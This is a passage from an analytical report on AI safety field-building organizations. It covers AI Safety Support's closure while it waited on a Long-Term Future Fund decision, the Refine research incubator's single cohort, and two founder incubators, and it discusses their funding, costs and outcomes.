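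It is not publicly known whether AISS received and kept the Future Fund's $200,000. The wiki entry lists the money as received, but its source is the Future Fund's own list of grants, and the fund never paid some of the grants it announced. If the money arrived by July 2022, AISS would have been less likely to have to return it than recipients of later FTX donations. Hepburn's explanations of the closure mention neither FTX nor a repayment. SFF also turned AISS down in at least one round after its grant.

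### Waiting for the LTFF

AISS's last hope was an application to the LTFF, which had already given it one grant. The application's date is not public, but the fund's record gives a sense of what Hepburn could have expected. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out 327 grants, accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening, and took a median of 29 days to respond.

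Hepburn waited until the money ran out. He later wrote that he lost a lot of sleep and worried about when he could politely send another reminder to someone who would decide whether he kept his job. He knew the people at the fund were probably overwhelmed too. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that most fund managers worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week and that EA Funds had one full-time employee.

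During the wait, Hepburn talked to a private donor who could have funded AISS for a year. According to Hepburn, the donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money, so it must have concerns about AISS that outsiders didn't know about. Hepburn could not correct this because he didn't know the reason for the delay either.

On 30 July 2023, a few weeks after that conversation, he announced that AISS was on an "indefinite pause". It had stopped working some time before. He kept the notice short because he expected that if he waited until he had a longer explanation, he would never publish one. He called it a pause because AISS might reopen one day, possibly under someone else, and said he was not looking for money. The pause applied to the services AISS ran itself. The legal charity went on supporting its other projects, as the later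 MATS grants show, and the Slack stayed open, although Hepburn wanted someone else to take it over. He had moved on to Ashgro, a new fiscal sponsorship organization.

A few days later he learned that a shortage of money had kept the LTFF from deciding. The fund disclosed in *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that it had put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40 percent of the grants it would otherwise have made. A reader asked whether the fund had told the people affected, having just spoken to another applicant who did not know about the hold. Someone else had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and was still waiting. The fund apologized to that person for the delay and for missing the emails.

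Hepburn concluded that AISS must have been good enough for a grant in normal times, since otherwise the fund would already have rejected it. This may well be right, but the fund was also overlooking emails, and some applications may have gone unanswered because nobody had finished examining them. The fund doesn't seem to have replied to Hepburn in public, so its opinion of AISS remains unknown.

Six weeks after the announcement, Linch reported that the worst of the LTFF's shortage was over. If AISS had still been waiting, a grant would have been possible again.

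### What one funder's silence told another

The private donor's hesitation was an information cascade that started from the fund's silence rather than a refusal. The donor had to guess why the fund had said nothing, and such a guess depends heavily on how much money the donor thinks the fund has.

Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose the donor starts out thinking AISS is as likely as not to deserve a grant. A fund with plenty of money soon pays the projects it likes, so perhaps only 10 percent of good projects are still waiting after several months. It takes longer to decide on projects it doubts, so perhaps 40 percent of weak projects are still waiting. Learning that AISS is still waiting should then lower the donor's estimate that it deserves a grant from 50 to 20 percent. Now suppose the fund is short of money. It still rejects most weak projects promptly but can't pay the good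 ones, so 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of weak ones are still waiting. Learning that AISS is still waiting should now raise the donor's estimate from 50 to 80 percent.

The donor in Hepburn's account reasoned correctly from a false belief about the LTFF's finances. The fund could have corrected that belief in one sentence, and it might have gained from doing so, since a donor who understood the shortage could have given to both. Hepburn thought he could have helped with both problems if he had known. Some applications were probably delayed by mislaid emails and overworked managers, which would make a fund's silence weaker evidence either way and give the fund another reason to explain it.

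A funder's silence can delay a second donor even if that donor has no doubts about the project. If the LTFF might still fund AISS, a private gift could prove unnecessary, and the donor may prefer to keep the money for something with no other chance of funding. When every donor waits for the others, the project can run out of money even though several would have funded it. A clear refusal would have been better for AISS, because Hepburn could have asked for the reason, passed it on and told the donor that no other money was coming.

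The LTFF had some excuse for saying little. It had introduced the hold as a temporary measure because it didn't know how much money it would have, and it may have hoped to approve the waiting grants within weeks. But it could have told applicants about the hold in a short email. A manager of the fund, discussing similar complaints from other applicants, admitted they had often felt that they did not "have it together on a basic level". One problem, the manager said, was that missing a first deadline makes it much easier to miss the next.

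Hepburn believed that a refusal could mislead people in a similar way. In his example, a funder turns down a project because it could crowd out a better version that the funder hopes will come along. Someone else then plans the better version, but hears of the refusal, concludes that funders don't want anything of the kind, and gives up. Hepburn also knew of potential donors who did not give to the LTFF because they had heard more bad stories than good ones about it.

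His proposals were mostly about making it certain when applicants would get an answer. He would rather wait 85 days after being promised an answer in 90 than wait 35 after being promised one in 30, so he wanted grantmakers to set a firm date that they could easily meet. He thought publishing an average wait made things worse, because an applicant who has waited a few days longer than average can't tell whether the answer is late. He compared it to a taxi app that shows the average wait over the past year but no map of where the car is. If he ever applied again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw if he had heard nothing by then.

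If Hepburn ran a fund, it would accept applications and donations together for 90 days, then close both, rank the applications and spend what it had. It would then publish the total amounts requested and paid so that everyone could see the gap. A grantmaker objected that some of the best grants need an answer within days, while others take so long to examine that a fund with fixed rounds would have to reject them before finishing its review. Hepburn accepted this and suggested separate funds for separate needs. A fixed decision date would clearly have been better for AISS. Its application was neither urgent at the start nor especially obscure, and a fund that had to answer by a certain day would have had to admit that it had no money.

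Hepburn praised Lightspeed Grants for giving applicants a clear date and keeping them informed, and asked why it had not run again. The head of Lightcone, the nonprofit behind it, replied that the round had distributed about $10 million but had required five evaluators at $20,000 each and roughly eight months of staff time. Repeating it would cost about $500,000 a year, and funders were not keen to pay for such work. Grantmakers, like support organizations, can have trouble funding their administration.

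Hepburn came to suspect that the LTFF did more harm than good, partly because its existence discouraged others from starting a better fund. He admitted he was hearing about an unusual number of bad experiences, because people had begun bringing them to him after AISS closed. He still encouraged people to apply to the fund, and thought it did good work that nobody else was trying to do. The LTFF is now closing, and according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about a quarter of its remaining budget is meant to help start a successor devoted to AI.

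### Exhaustion and money

When a reader asked whether he had burnt out or run out of funds, Hepburn answered yes to both. Another commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, the closure was entirely due to lack of funding, and added that restarting is not easy because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. This matches Hepburn's own account, in which he had given up at some point during the wait without realizing it, and by then a grant would only have kept him going until the next application was due.

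Nearly everything he wrote about his exhaustion concerns applying for money. He said a core part of the decision was not wanting to be an applicant again. He did not complain about the callers, the events or the administration. He went on to do more fiscal sponsorship and still planned to set up a research organization in Britain, which suggests he was not tired of AI safety or of helping people. Being turned down doesn't seem to have worn him out either. He wrote quite cheerfully about SFF, which had funded AISS in one round and not in a later one. He had looked at the new projects SFF chose instead, found them excellent and thought the decision fair. SFF has application deadlines and two rounds a year, so applicants know when a decision has been made and when to try again.

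The burnout therefore seems to have come mostly from the funding process, though other causes may have contributed. Hepburn had lost his co-founder in 2021 and carried on with a small team, and he might have lasted longer with someone to share the applications. He also wrote most of his account after the closure, when the wait was what angered him most. He was aware of this, and had put off writing because he expected to produce a rant. But nobody has offered a competing explanation, and Hepburn's account doesn't mention doubts about whether the services were worth providing, which weighed on Alfrink at RAISE.

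He turned down offers of funding in the same notice that named lack of funding as a cause, because he was exhausted and money alone could no longer solve the problem. A grant a few months earlier might have solved it, even if he had still wanted to leave. It would have paid for a year in which he could look for a successor and hand over the callers, mailing lists and contacts while the services were still running. By July 2023, a successor would have had to apply for a grant and then restart the services.

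## Refine: one cohort of conceptual researchers, 2022

Refine was a research incubator that paid five people to look for new approaches to the alignment problem. It ran once, from August to October 2022. Adam Shimi had the idea and ran the program while leading a small team that studied how researchers make progress. His employer, Conjecture, hosted Refine and handled the administration. Conjecture was an alignment company in London that had begun in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. One participant was Linda Linsefors, who had left AI Safety Support (AISS) the year before. Refine was more selective than AISS, which had tried to help anyone who asked. It also expected far more of its participants, since Shimi wanted each to leave with a research agenda quite unlike the field's existing ones.

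### Why Shimi wanted more approaches

Shimi explained his reasoning in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach to alignment looked to him like a full solution, but he expected many to be "productive mistakes", meaning wrong or incomplete ideas that later researchers can build on. Drawing on the history of science, he argued that when evidence about a problem is hard to get, many people each describe the problem in their own way and find part of the evidence, and somebody may put the parts together at the end. The answer seldom comes from a lone genius. He referred readers to the philosopher Hasok Chang's chapters on electrolysis and on the chemists' theory of atoms.

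On this view, alignment needed more conceptual researchers and more variety among them, and Shimi thought three things stood in the way. First, programs mostly placed newcomers under an established researcher, and they picked up that researcher's idea of the problem along with the skills, which made it hard to try anything very different later. Second, many people thought they had to meet requirements such as knowing all the earlier literature, mastering mathematics and philosophy, or having a background in machine learning. Shimi disagreed. He thought a few key ideas were enough to begin with, and that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics. Third, people who started on their own lacked feedback, since even established researchers got little on the AI Alignment Forum, where much of this research appears.

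The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Historians of science write mostly about problems that somebody eventually solved. They can show that people often tried many approaches to those problems, but not that more approaches would have solved the rest. The point about mentors is more convincing, but it creates a difficulty for any program based on it, because newcomers need feedback and whoever gives it will also have a view of the problem.

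Shimi proposed "generalist mentors", people who understand the problem well and can see the value and the faults in almost any approach. They would also spare the few established conceptual researchers from mentoring. Shimi was Refine's only generalist mentor in 2022.

### Two weeks of teaching and ten weeks of ideas

The LTFF paid for the cohort. Refine covered participants' travel and housing and gave them a stipend, which Shimi had planned at about $3,000 a month after tax. At that rate, stipends for five people over three months came to about $45,000, nearly twice the fund's median grant, not counting travel, housing, or Shimi's time. The plan was to start in France for administrative reasons and then move to Conjecture's offices in London. Participants owed the company nothing in return and didn't have to work on its research or stay in touch afterward.

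Shimi offered to help them find a "research bet" and get money for it. He meant an idea promising enough to work on for a few months to find out whether it deserves more work. A bet is smaller than a research agenda, which can occupy a person or a team for years.

Shimi mainly wanted participants who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for founders who keep finding new things to try when a plan fails. His second criterion was access to unusual ideas, and his third was an understanding of alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already closely involved with the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

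Before the start, the group read five forum posts by established researchers who see the problem differently. The first week was about the history and philosophy of science, and the second about the nature of the alignment problem. Two of Shimi's own ideas had an important place in the teaching:

- **Epistemological vigilance** is the habit of checking whether the assumptions that make ordinary science and engineering work also hold for the problem at hand. An engineer can usually build a prototype, watch it fail and try again, for example, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might not allow a second try.
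- **Unbounded atomic optimization** is a description of what makes alignment hard, whatever kind of AI system one has in mind. Something is changing the world to suit a goal, nobody knows an upper limit to how much it can change ("unbounded"), and nobody can interrupt it partway ("atomic", as programmers call an operation that either runs to the end or doesn't run at all).

*Refine's First Blog Post Day* reports that the participants published their first posts after one week of reading, discussion and exercises.

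Participants spent the remaining ten weeks repeating the same process. A participant came up with an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who asked what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. They closed the idea if it was irrelevant, if it could wait, or if neither of them saw a way to improve or extend it. The participant then wrote up what there was and looked for another idea. If they left the idea open, they took up the questions the discussion had raised in the next round. Shimi pushed for many ideas at first and planned to spend October on making them clear to outsiders.

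Five established researchers, Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth, agreed to read the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them. Shimi tried to keep judgment out of the program itself. He thought that people who feel constantly evaluated become anxious, and that researchers with unusual ideas already have to endure long periods of looking like failures. He would act as an evaluator only when selecting participants and writing the post-mortem, and would otherwise just help.

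### Zero out of five

The post-mortem, *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022), appeared on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished. Shimi reported that two participants were pursuing their own research bets, though neither was radically different from established approaches. Another was still forming a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi had wanted researchers with radically different agendas, so he scored the program 0 out of 5 and said the pilot had failed by its original measure.

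Other measures give the same five people very different scores.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Had a radically different research agenda | 0 of 5 |
| Were pursuing a research bet of their own | 2 of 5 |
| Were pursuing a bet or still forming one | 3 of 5 |
| Had research or field-building to go on with | 4 of 5 |
| Would highly recommend Refine | 5 of 5 |
| Thought it more useful than what they would otherwise have done | 5 of 5 |

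The count of two out of five comes closest to measuring what Shimi had offered recruits, which was help in finding a bet. By that standard the pilot was a fair start. The count of zero out of five matters more to a funder because it measures whether Refine produced anything that existing programs could not. Shimi had justified a new program by the need for variety, and a participant who leaves with a variation on an established approach could perhaps have found it under an ordinary mentor.

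The perfect scores come from an exit survey. Participants had just spent three months with Shimi, who was asking the questions, on a stipend and in free housing, and they could only guess what they would have done otherwise. Still, Shimi asked about counterfactual impact and published the answers, which neither RAISE nor AISS did, and all five participants could have answered that the program was pleasant but they would have done as well alone.

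The participants also wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, five each on average. Shimi found some of them exciting. The number of posts is not very informative, because they ranged from a newcomer's guide to technical AI safety to Gietelink Oldenziel's "All the posts I will never write". Readers' votes were modest. On the AI Alignment Forum's page for *Refine*, eight posts by Chin, Bricman and Gietelink Oldenziel have between 12 and 23 points, and Shimi's post-mortem has 51. But votes measure how many people read and liked a post, so a strange new idea from an unknown writer would probably get few even if it were right.

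Outside opinion would have been the best evidence, but Shimi did not report the five evaluators' judgments individually, so the published score of zero is his own. Several alignment researchers told him that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. He added that some participants had been working on alignment before they came, so not all of that understanding was due to Refine, and that he had heard negative feedback too. He gave extra weight to the praise because people in the field are generally so critical.

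A day earlier, Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion, calling Refine a better field-building effort than research effort. It reported that most participants valued the program mainly for immersing them in the field and teaching them what is hard about alignment. It also concluded that most of Conjecture's own work had made no meaningful progress on alignment either, including a popular post on language models that had taken months, and said the company was looking for results that plainly work. Hardly any program for newcomers could have met such a severe standard within three months.

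### What the participants did next

Later work by four of the five gives a fuller picture than the score could in November 2022.

Chin is the clearest example of someone who kept developing an idea from Refine after the program ended. At Refine he looked at what AI safety could learn from the safety engineering of physical systems, and in one post he proposed treating AI safety as a safety engineering problem. He then moved into governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Chin Ze Shen* lists him as a research affiliate and as a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into draft text for technical standards that support laws such as the European Union's AI Act. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applied the engineers' scheme of hazard, event and consequence to six kinds of catastrophe. For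 weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Laying out the steps from hazard to consequence shows where someone could intervene.

Bricman also turned to practical work on dangerous capabilities, and by December 2023 he was at the company Straumli AI. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to test in public whether a language model knows how to help with, for example, bioterrorism. An ordinary benchmark is published with its correct answers, which in this case would be a manual for attackers. A hashmark includes only a scrambled version of each answer, produced by a cryptographic function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. A tester scrambles the model's answer in the same way and checks whether the two match.

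Leake stayed closest to what Shimi had hoped for. With a grant from the LTFF, Leake worked as an independent alignment researcher and founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit. Its announcement, *Orthogonal*, says it would focus on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what goal-directed systems are, and above all on QACI, a proposal for giving a superintelligent system a formally defined goal. Several other researchers intended to join full time. The announcement also says that the nonprofit largely shares the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of AI risk, so by a strict standard its agenda might again not count as radically different.

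Gietelink Oldenziel also remained in theoretical alignment. The forum profile *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel* lists posts from early 2025 about two conferences, ILIAD2 and one on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, and a review of the year at the research organization Timaeus.

Shimi had predicted that most or all of the participants would make relevant contributions to the field, and that looks about right for these four. But they might have made similar contributions without Refine, since Shimi chose them for their resourcefulness and two were already well connected. The best evidence that Refine had an effect is that Chin's research three years later returned to the subject he explored in 2022. However, that research is about governance and risk management, so it would not have counted toward the goal of creating conceptual alignment researchers.

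### Advertising, selection and teaching

Shimi traced the result to three faults in how he had run the program. He had advertised on the websites and in the chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, a related community interested in reasoning well. Many people in AI safety already came from these communities, and linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. The cohort was varied by nationality, which mattered to Shimi because people outside the United States had few in-person programs open to them, but its members had read many of the same things. Reaching other professions would have taken a deliberate effort. Even PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, had trouble attracting social scientists.

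He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits that people need to do independent conceptual research straight after the program: wanting to start at once, coping with the emotional and material strain of working alone, coming up with ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but each fell short on at least one.

Correcting both faults in one program would be difficult. A sociologist who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to want to leave a career for it immediately, and the people who do want to are mostly already reading the websites where Refine advertised. Wider advertising brings in people with more unusual ideas but less commitment. An organizer could recruit widely and give people a long time to decide, although three months is hardly enough for that, or recruit insiders who are ready to start and accept that they think alike.

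The last fault was in the teaching. Refine had mostly consisted of discussing unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance and giving feedback on ideas. Shimi came to think that participants should first have built a detailed understanding of the problem through exercises, early practice in finding flaws in other people's accounts of alignment, and a brief overview of current research. They all eventually gained that understanding, but if they had done so sooner, he would have spent less effort working out how their ideas related to alignment and more on improving them.

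When Shimi first announced Refine, he planned to spend a full month on the different accounts of alignment and the assumptions behind them, but by July he had cut the teaching to two weeks. Less teaching suited his worry about molding people, but it left the participants spending much of their discussion time on two of his own concepts. All five also had him as their mentor, although the program was meant to free newcomers from one mentor's view of the problem. Shimi seems to have noticed something like this, since he wrote that all he really offered was his own idiosyncratic ideas, which he could share without running an incubator. Several generalist mentors who disagreed with each other might have served the purpose better.

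### Training researchers or doing the research

A second round could have corrected all of those faults, and Shimi had expected further cohorts when he announced the first. He gave up the plan because he had come to doubt the goal. Solving alignment requires someone to find out what concretely needs doing and what sort of person could do it. He argued that an organizer who trains researchers to find their own directions leaves these questions to the next generation. That can be the right choice if there is plenty of time, because trained people train others and the benefit compounds, but Shimi thought there was little time. He would still have considered it if he had had no ideas of his own, but his team at Conjecture was working on those same questions.

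Shimi gave two independent arguments for stopping Refine. The first, which applies to field-building in general, was that creating new researchers pays off too late when little time is left. The second was that he considered himself worse at field-building than nearly every field-builder he knew, and believed that almost nobody else was doing his kind of research. The second is a good reason for him to stop running Refine, but it doesn't rule out someone better suited taking over. Shimi also cited the growth of SERI MATS as a reason to stop, although in July he had described it as an "accelerated PhD" in established approaches. When a reader pointed out the difference, he said the organizers of SERI MATS were taking up some of his ideas, and that the main thing he didn't expect them to cover was recruiting people from very different backgrounds.

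The general argument also counts against the work Shimi chose instead. His team wanted to understand how researchers produce knowledge, so that alignment researchers could do it better. That too is a way of helping other people solve the problem, and it succeeds only if they do. The team's results were no better either. Conjecture's retrospective said that its work so far had mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it. Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy*, which laid out the team's next plans, admitted that the team had failed to explain convincingly, even to itself, how better theories of knowledge would quickly improve alignment research. Shimi may have been right that nobody else would do this work, but his comparison favored it, because he judged the program by the results he had just counted and the research by results he could still hope for.

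He does not list lack of money among his reasons, even though he was writing less than two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Neither he nor Conjecture mentions asking for a second grant. Money may have mattered indirectly. Conjecture said it still believed in trying many approaches at once, but with limited funds it would concentrate its own research on a single agenda for the time being. A program meant to multiply approaches was a poorer fit for a company that was narrowing its own, and the retrospective described field-building as useful but not direct progress. Conjecture was still pleased with how its fiscal sponsorship of two other training programs in London was going, which took much less of its researchers' time.

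### Whether five people in three months could have succeeded

The researchers Shimi took as models were Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger, Byrnes, Paul Christiano "and the others". In well over a decade, the field had produced only a handful of such people, so a program that turned even one newcomer in ten into a researcher like them would have been remarkable.

If each Refine participant independently had a 10 percent chance of developing a radically new agenda, the chance that all five would fall short was 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. With a 5 percent chance each, it was 77 percent, and even with 20 percent it was 33 percent. Zero successes out of five is strong evidence only against success rates of about 45 percent or more, which nobody should have expected. At a 10 percent rate, an organizer would need 29 participants, or six cohorts of this size, to have a 95 percent chance of at least one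 success.

The program could also have been worth funding at a low success rate. At the planned stipend of $9,000 per person, each new agenda would cost $90,000 in stipends if 10 percent of participants succeeded, and $450,000 if 2 percent did. Housing, travel and staff would raise both figures, perhaps several times over. Some funders would pay the lower price for a promising new line of research but not the higher one, and a single cohort of five is too small to show which they would be paying.

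However, Shimi knew more than the count. He had talked with each participant for three months and could see that nobody was close, and which traits each of them lacked. Five near misses would have taught him something different. Aiming for such a rare outcome also has a practical drawback, because an organizer who changed the teaching or the selection would need years of cohorts to find out whether the change had helped.

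A more common outcome that tends to come before the rare one would be easier to learn from. Two people suggested such outcomes in 2024, in a discussion under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a report on whom the field's employers and funders wanted. One considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. This person thought that even a perfectly run program would rarely lead to a wholly new direction, and that the usual success would be a variation on an existing one. The other proposed asking established researchers whether participants were well on their way, such as whether they were resourceful, had their own ideas, discarded bad ones and didn't avoid the hard parts of the problem. Refine had already recruited five people who could have answered this.

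Both commenters also thought three months was too short, and one said getting started on conceptual alignment takes ten times as long. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) lends this some support. Based on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organizations, it concluded that people whose strength is original conceptual thinking often need a long time to produce important work, because they first have to absorb many different accounts of the problem. Leake's organization fits this pattern, since it didn't exist when Shimi counted the results.

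A program ten times as long would last two and a half years, and stipends for five people would total $450,000. One commenter wanted funders to support able young people for a similar period, three years, with little evaluation along the way. Ryan Kidd, an author of the report and one of the people behind MATS, answered that this sounded like paying for exploratory doctorates. The commenter doubted that universities would allow the necessary freedom. They knew something about roughly a dozen professors on a list of possible supervisors, and guessed that only one or two of them would be happy to support a student with no established topic. Kidd was unsure that money would help young researchers much without mentors, feedback and colleagues, which was the problem Shimi had started from in 2022.

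Longer programs are also riskier for participants. Someone who spends two years in a poor environment loses much more than someone who spends three months in one, and the commenter who admired Refine said they would be comfortable running a longer version only if it were flexible enough not to hold people back. Graduates would then have to find funding for their ideas. The funders yams and colleagues interviewed saw plenty of talented applicants but preferred proposals in a few existing directions to many speculative new agendas. If that was already true in 2022, a participant who fully met Shimi's goal might have had more trouble getting a grant than the two who missed it with more familiar ideas.

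Kidd, who could also award grants through Manifund, said he would consider funding a new Refine if anyone wanted to start one. One commenter offered to help with the design and grant applications, and perhaps to mentor, if someone else took the lead.

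## Two founder incubators: the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project and Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team

While Refine paid people to look for their own research directions, two other programs were founder incubators, which looked for people to start and lead new organizations. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship (LE) Project ran from April 2020 to May 2021. It was interested in AI safety, biological risks, society's ability to withstand disasters, and projects that would strengthen effective altruism itself. The Existential Security Team worked on incubation from April to December 2023 as part of Rethink Priorities, a research institute founded in 2018. Its name refers to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would never recover. The team's remit was similarly broad at first, but it narrowed to AI after about two months. Its members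 had colleagues, administrative staff and other work to return to, whereas the LE Project was little more than its three founders.

### A year of pilots

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the LE Project. Open Philanthropy gave it $180,000 in February 2020 and another $500,000 that September, and the LTFF set aside $200,000 for it to pass on to founders. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its fiscal sponsor. Between one and three people worked on the project at any time, for a total of about two person-years of full-time work. They had no website because they thought describing the project publicly without overselling entrepreneurship would take a lot of work. They wanted to find out what kind of help founders needed, and did not expect to launch many organizations in the first year.

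The team began with a survey in June 2020. More than 250 people who considered themselves current or possible longtermist entrepreneurs responded, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. The team later defined longtermist experience as roughly one or two years or more of work in a relevant field, such as AI safety, and the ability to contribute to it. In early 2021, the team held 40 long interviews, mostly with people from the survey, and estimated that between one and three dozen people had both kinds of experience.

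Survey respondents often named access to funding as an obstacle, but most interviewees said that funding was not what held them back. They lacked a structure to work in and advisers who could help them think an idea through. Some interviewees said they had no idea how to approach funders without connections, so the survey respondents may have lacked introductions more than money.

In the summer of 2020 Leung also advised three existing organizations on strategy. They rated the sessions as very useful, but she stopped because she thought they would have had the same discussions without her. The most promising young organizations could mostly already find help, and there were fewer than 20 longtermist startups. This persuaded the team that an incubator should focus on creating new organizations.

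The main attempt to do so was a part-time fellowship in the fall of 2020. Ten fellows joined without being tied to an idea and spent ten weeks looking for one, with weekly coaching, group meetings and introductions to advisers. One dropped out and four formed pairs, which left seven groups to pitch for up to $100,000 each. Five of the seven applied for money. A panel of four people from the effective altruism funding world rejected two and made offers to three:

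| Plan | Offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research on physical measures that protect life or raise productivity, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war or earthquakes | $53,000 for six months, renewable | Josh Jacobson accepted and began work |
| Exploring ways to expand effective altruism, including outreach around books | $30,000 for three months, renewable | The team expected to decline and chose other work |
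| A career change | An invitation to apply for $16,000 | The fellow found a job in a related area |

The fellowship started only one project, which was not about AI. It cost about $80,000, of which $50,000 was for staff time and $30,000 for stipends. The fellows worked an average of 16 hours a week, or about 1,500 hours in total, and staff and advisers spent nearly as many, about 1,300.

One accepted offer is a poor result, and the organizers said the fellowship fell short of what they intended. They admitted that their enthusiasm for the fellows had kept them from seeing some weaknesses, and that they had not challenged the fellows enough about the limits of their expertise. But each fellow also had only sixteen hours a week for ten weeks, equivalent to four weeks of full-time work, to choose a problem, learn what others had tried, perhaps find a co-founder, and convince a cautious panel.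 The organizers thought a later round should ask for more hours and put more effort into matching co-founders.

In the spring of 2021, the team tried choosing ideas first and then finding founders for them. It picked 15 ideas from existing lists and looked for an "idea patron" for each, a respected person in the movement who would advise whoever took it on. It then approached about 50 possible founders. Ninety percent replied, and 12 people (24 percent) applied to lead a project. The team found at least some promising candidates for every idea, including those that required specialized experience.

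Only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron evaluated candidates. Patrons either lost enthusiasm as they discussed the details or decided it was the wrong time to commit. Some ideas turned out to need a research project before anyone could sensibly found an organization. Others needed more support than the team could promise, because by then it did not know how long it would exist. The pilot is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to take on an idea than of how many organizations this kind of matchmaking could produce.

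### Money left over and nobody to carry on

The LE Project shut down in May 2021 mainly because it ran out of staff. One founder had left in the fall of 2020 for an unexpected job offer they considered more valuable. Another decided to go to graduate school, and the third did not want to run the project alone.

The project's founders had attractive alternatives and took them. They did not describe the kind of exhaustion that ended AI Safety Support, and lack of funding does not explain the closure. The project had spent about $300,000, less than half of what Open Philanthropy had granted, and most of the LTFF's money for founders was also unused.

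Doubts about the work probably contributed. One founder was unsure how valuable the program was, and the three disagreed about how promising incubation was in general. They thought some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising or easier to make progress on. After a year of pilots, they had encouraging signs and one funded project, which gave them little reason to turn down good jobs.

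By the end the team had contact details for more than 400 people interested in starting something, but any one of them might not have been able to take over. The founders had concluded that running a longtermist incubator required experience in both starting organizations and advising startups, good knowledge of the relevant fields, and a strong reputation with funders. In retrospect, they were not sure they had the right background themselves. They recommended that nobody attempt such a broad incubator again, and that several narrower groups each take on part of the work, such as a team of AI specialists who would develop and launch organizations in their own field.

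### From 300 ideas to one launch

Rethink Priorities created what became the Existential Security Team in early 2022, when money was plentiful. The team first focused mainly on "megaprojects", which could use very large amounts of money and staff. It gave these up after FTX collapsed, and Rethink Priorities' strategy for 2023 allotted 65 percent of the team's time to helping founders start projects of any size (Rethink Priorities, 2023). In June the team made this its only task and limited it to AI. Most of its best ideas already concerned AI, and it hoped a narrower field would let it build expertise and contacts.

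The Existential Security Team had four full-time members, including its leader, Ben Snodin, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and in finance. *Incubating AI x-risk projects* (Snodin, 2023) reports that Rethink Priorities put about 2.5 FTE-years into incubation between 1 April and 1 December, including some help with the founder search from its Special Projects team, which handles administration for outside projects.

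The team collected ideas from people in the field and added its own. It ranked them with a weighted factor model, scoring each idea on several criteria, multiplying each score by the criterion's importance, and adding up the results. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists the criteria as potential impact, cost, the risk of doing harm, how easily a founder could try the idea on a small scale, and how neglected it was. The team investigated the highest-ranked ideas further and wrote plans for the few it wanted to launch.

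| Stage | Number of ideas | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First list | About 300 | |
| Serious consideration | 19 | 6% |
| Search for founders | 4 | 21% |
| Founders ready to start | 1 | 25% |

The team made its biggest cut at the beginning, when it dropped about 280 ideas. Scoring can discard weak ideas quickly if the scores are good, but Snodin came to think that the scoring system had not been the best choice. He would have put more effort into understanding what the central people in AI safety thought, or into learning one area thoroughly, such as US AI policy, before considering specific projects. At least once, the team checked an area fairly carefully, concluded that almost no one was working on it, and then found that other groups already were. Scoring neglectedness accurately requires knowing who is doing what, and much of that information is unpublished.

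In June 2023 Rethink Priorities published 20 of the ideas. Its five tentative favorites included better information security at leading AI companies, help for researchers who wanted to move from improving AI systems to making them safe, and field-building for AI policy. The last of these led to the team's only external launch, a program to prepare university students concerned about AI risk for careers in US policy.

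Rethink Priorities advertised for a founder or a pair of founders, with a deadline of 25 September. The founders would first run a cheap pilot, such as a policy competition on a campus, and use the results to apply for grants. Rethink Priorities promised seed funding, help with research and administration, and a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax for full-time work. It could not sponsor visas. Applicants had to be motivated to reduce extreme risks from AI, but knowledge of AI governance and US policy was desirable, not required.

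The team aimed to launch one project by the end of October, then moved the goal to the end of November. In the end, the founders were due to start in January 2024. A two-month delay is small for a new activity, and Snodin did not count it heavily against the team. The staff also ran their own AI advocacy project, which grew out of the incubation work and took another 0.4 FTE-years.

Snodin estimated very roughly that five people with similar skills could launch two projects a year, which again comes to 2.5 FTE-years each. If an employee costs twice a salary of $50,000, each project would take $250,000 in staff costs, plus about $65,000 that the institute set aside for the new project. The LE Project had spent about $300,000 and two FTE-years, and one of its fellows had begun a funded project. The two teams used different methods but spent similar amounts per project started. A team that only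 repeated a tested method might spend less, since both teams spent part of their time working out what to do. These amounts cover only the start of a project, and most of the money needed to build an organization comes later.

### Three reasons for giving up incubation

By the time Snodin published his reflections in December 2023, the team had decided to no longer look for outside founders by default. It would consider other ways to support good projects, including running them inside Rethink Priorities. Snodin gave three main reasons for the change.

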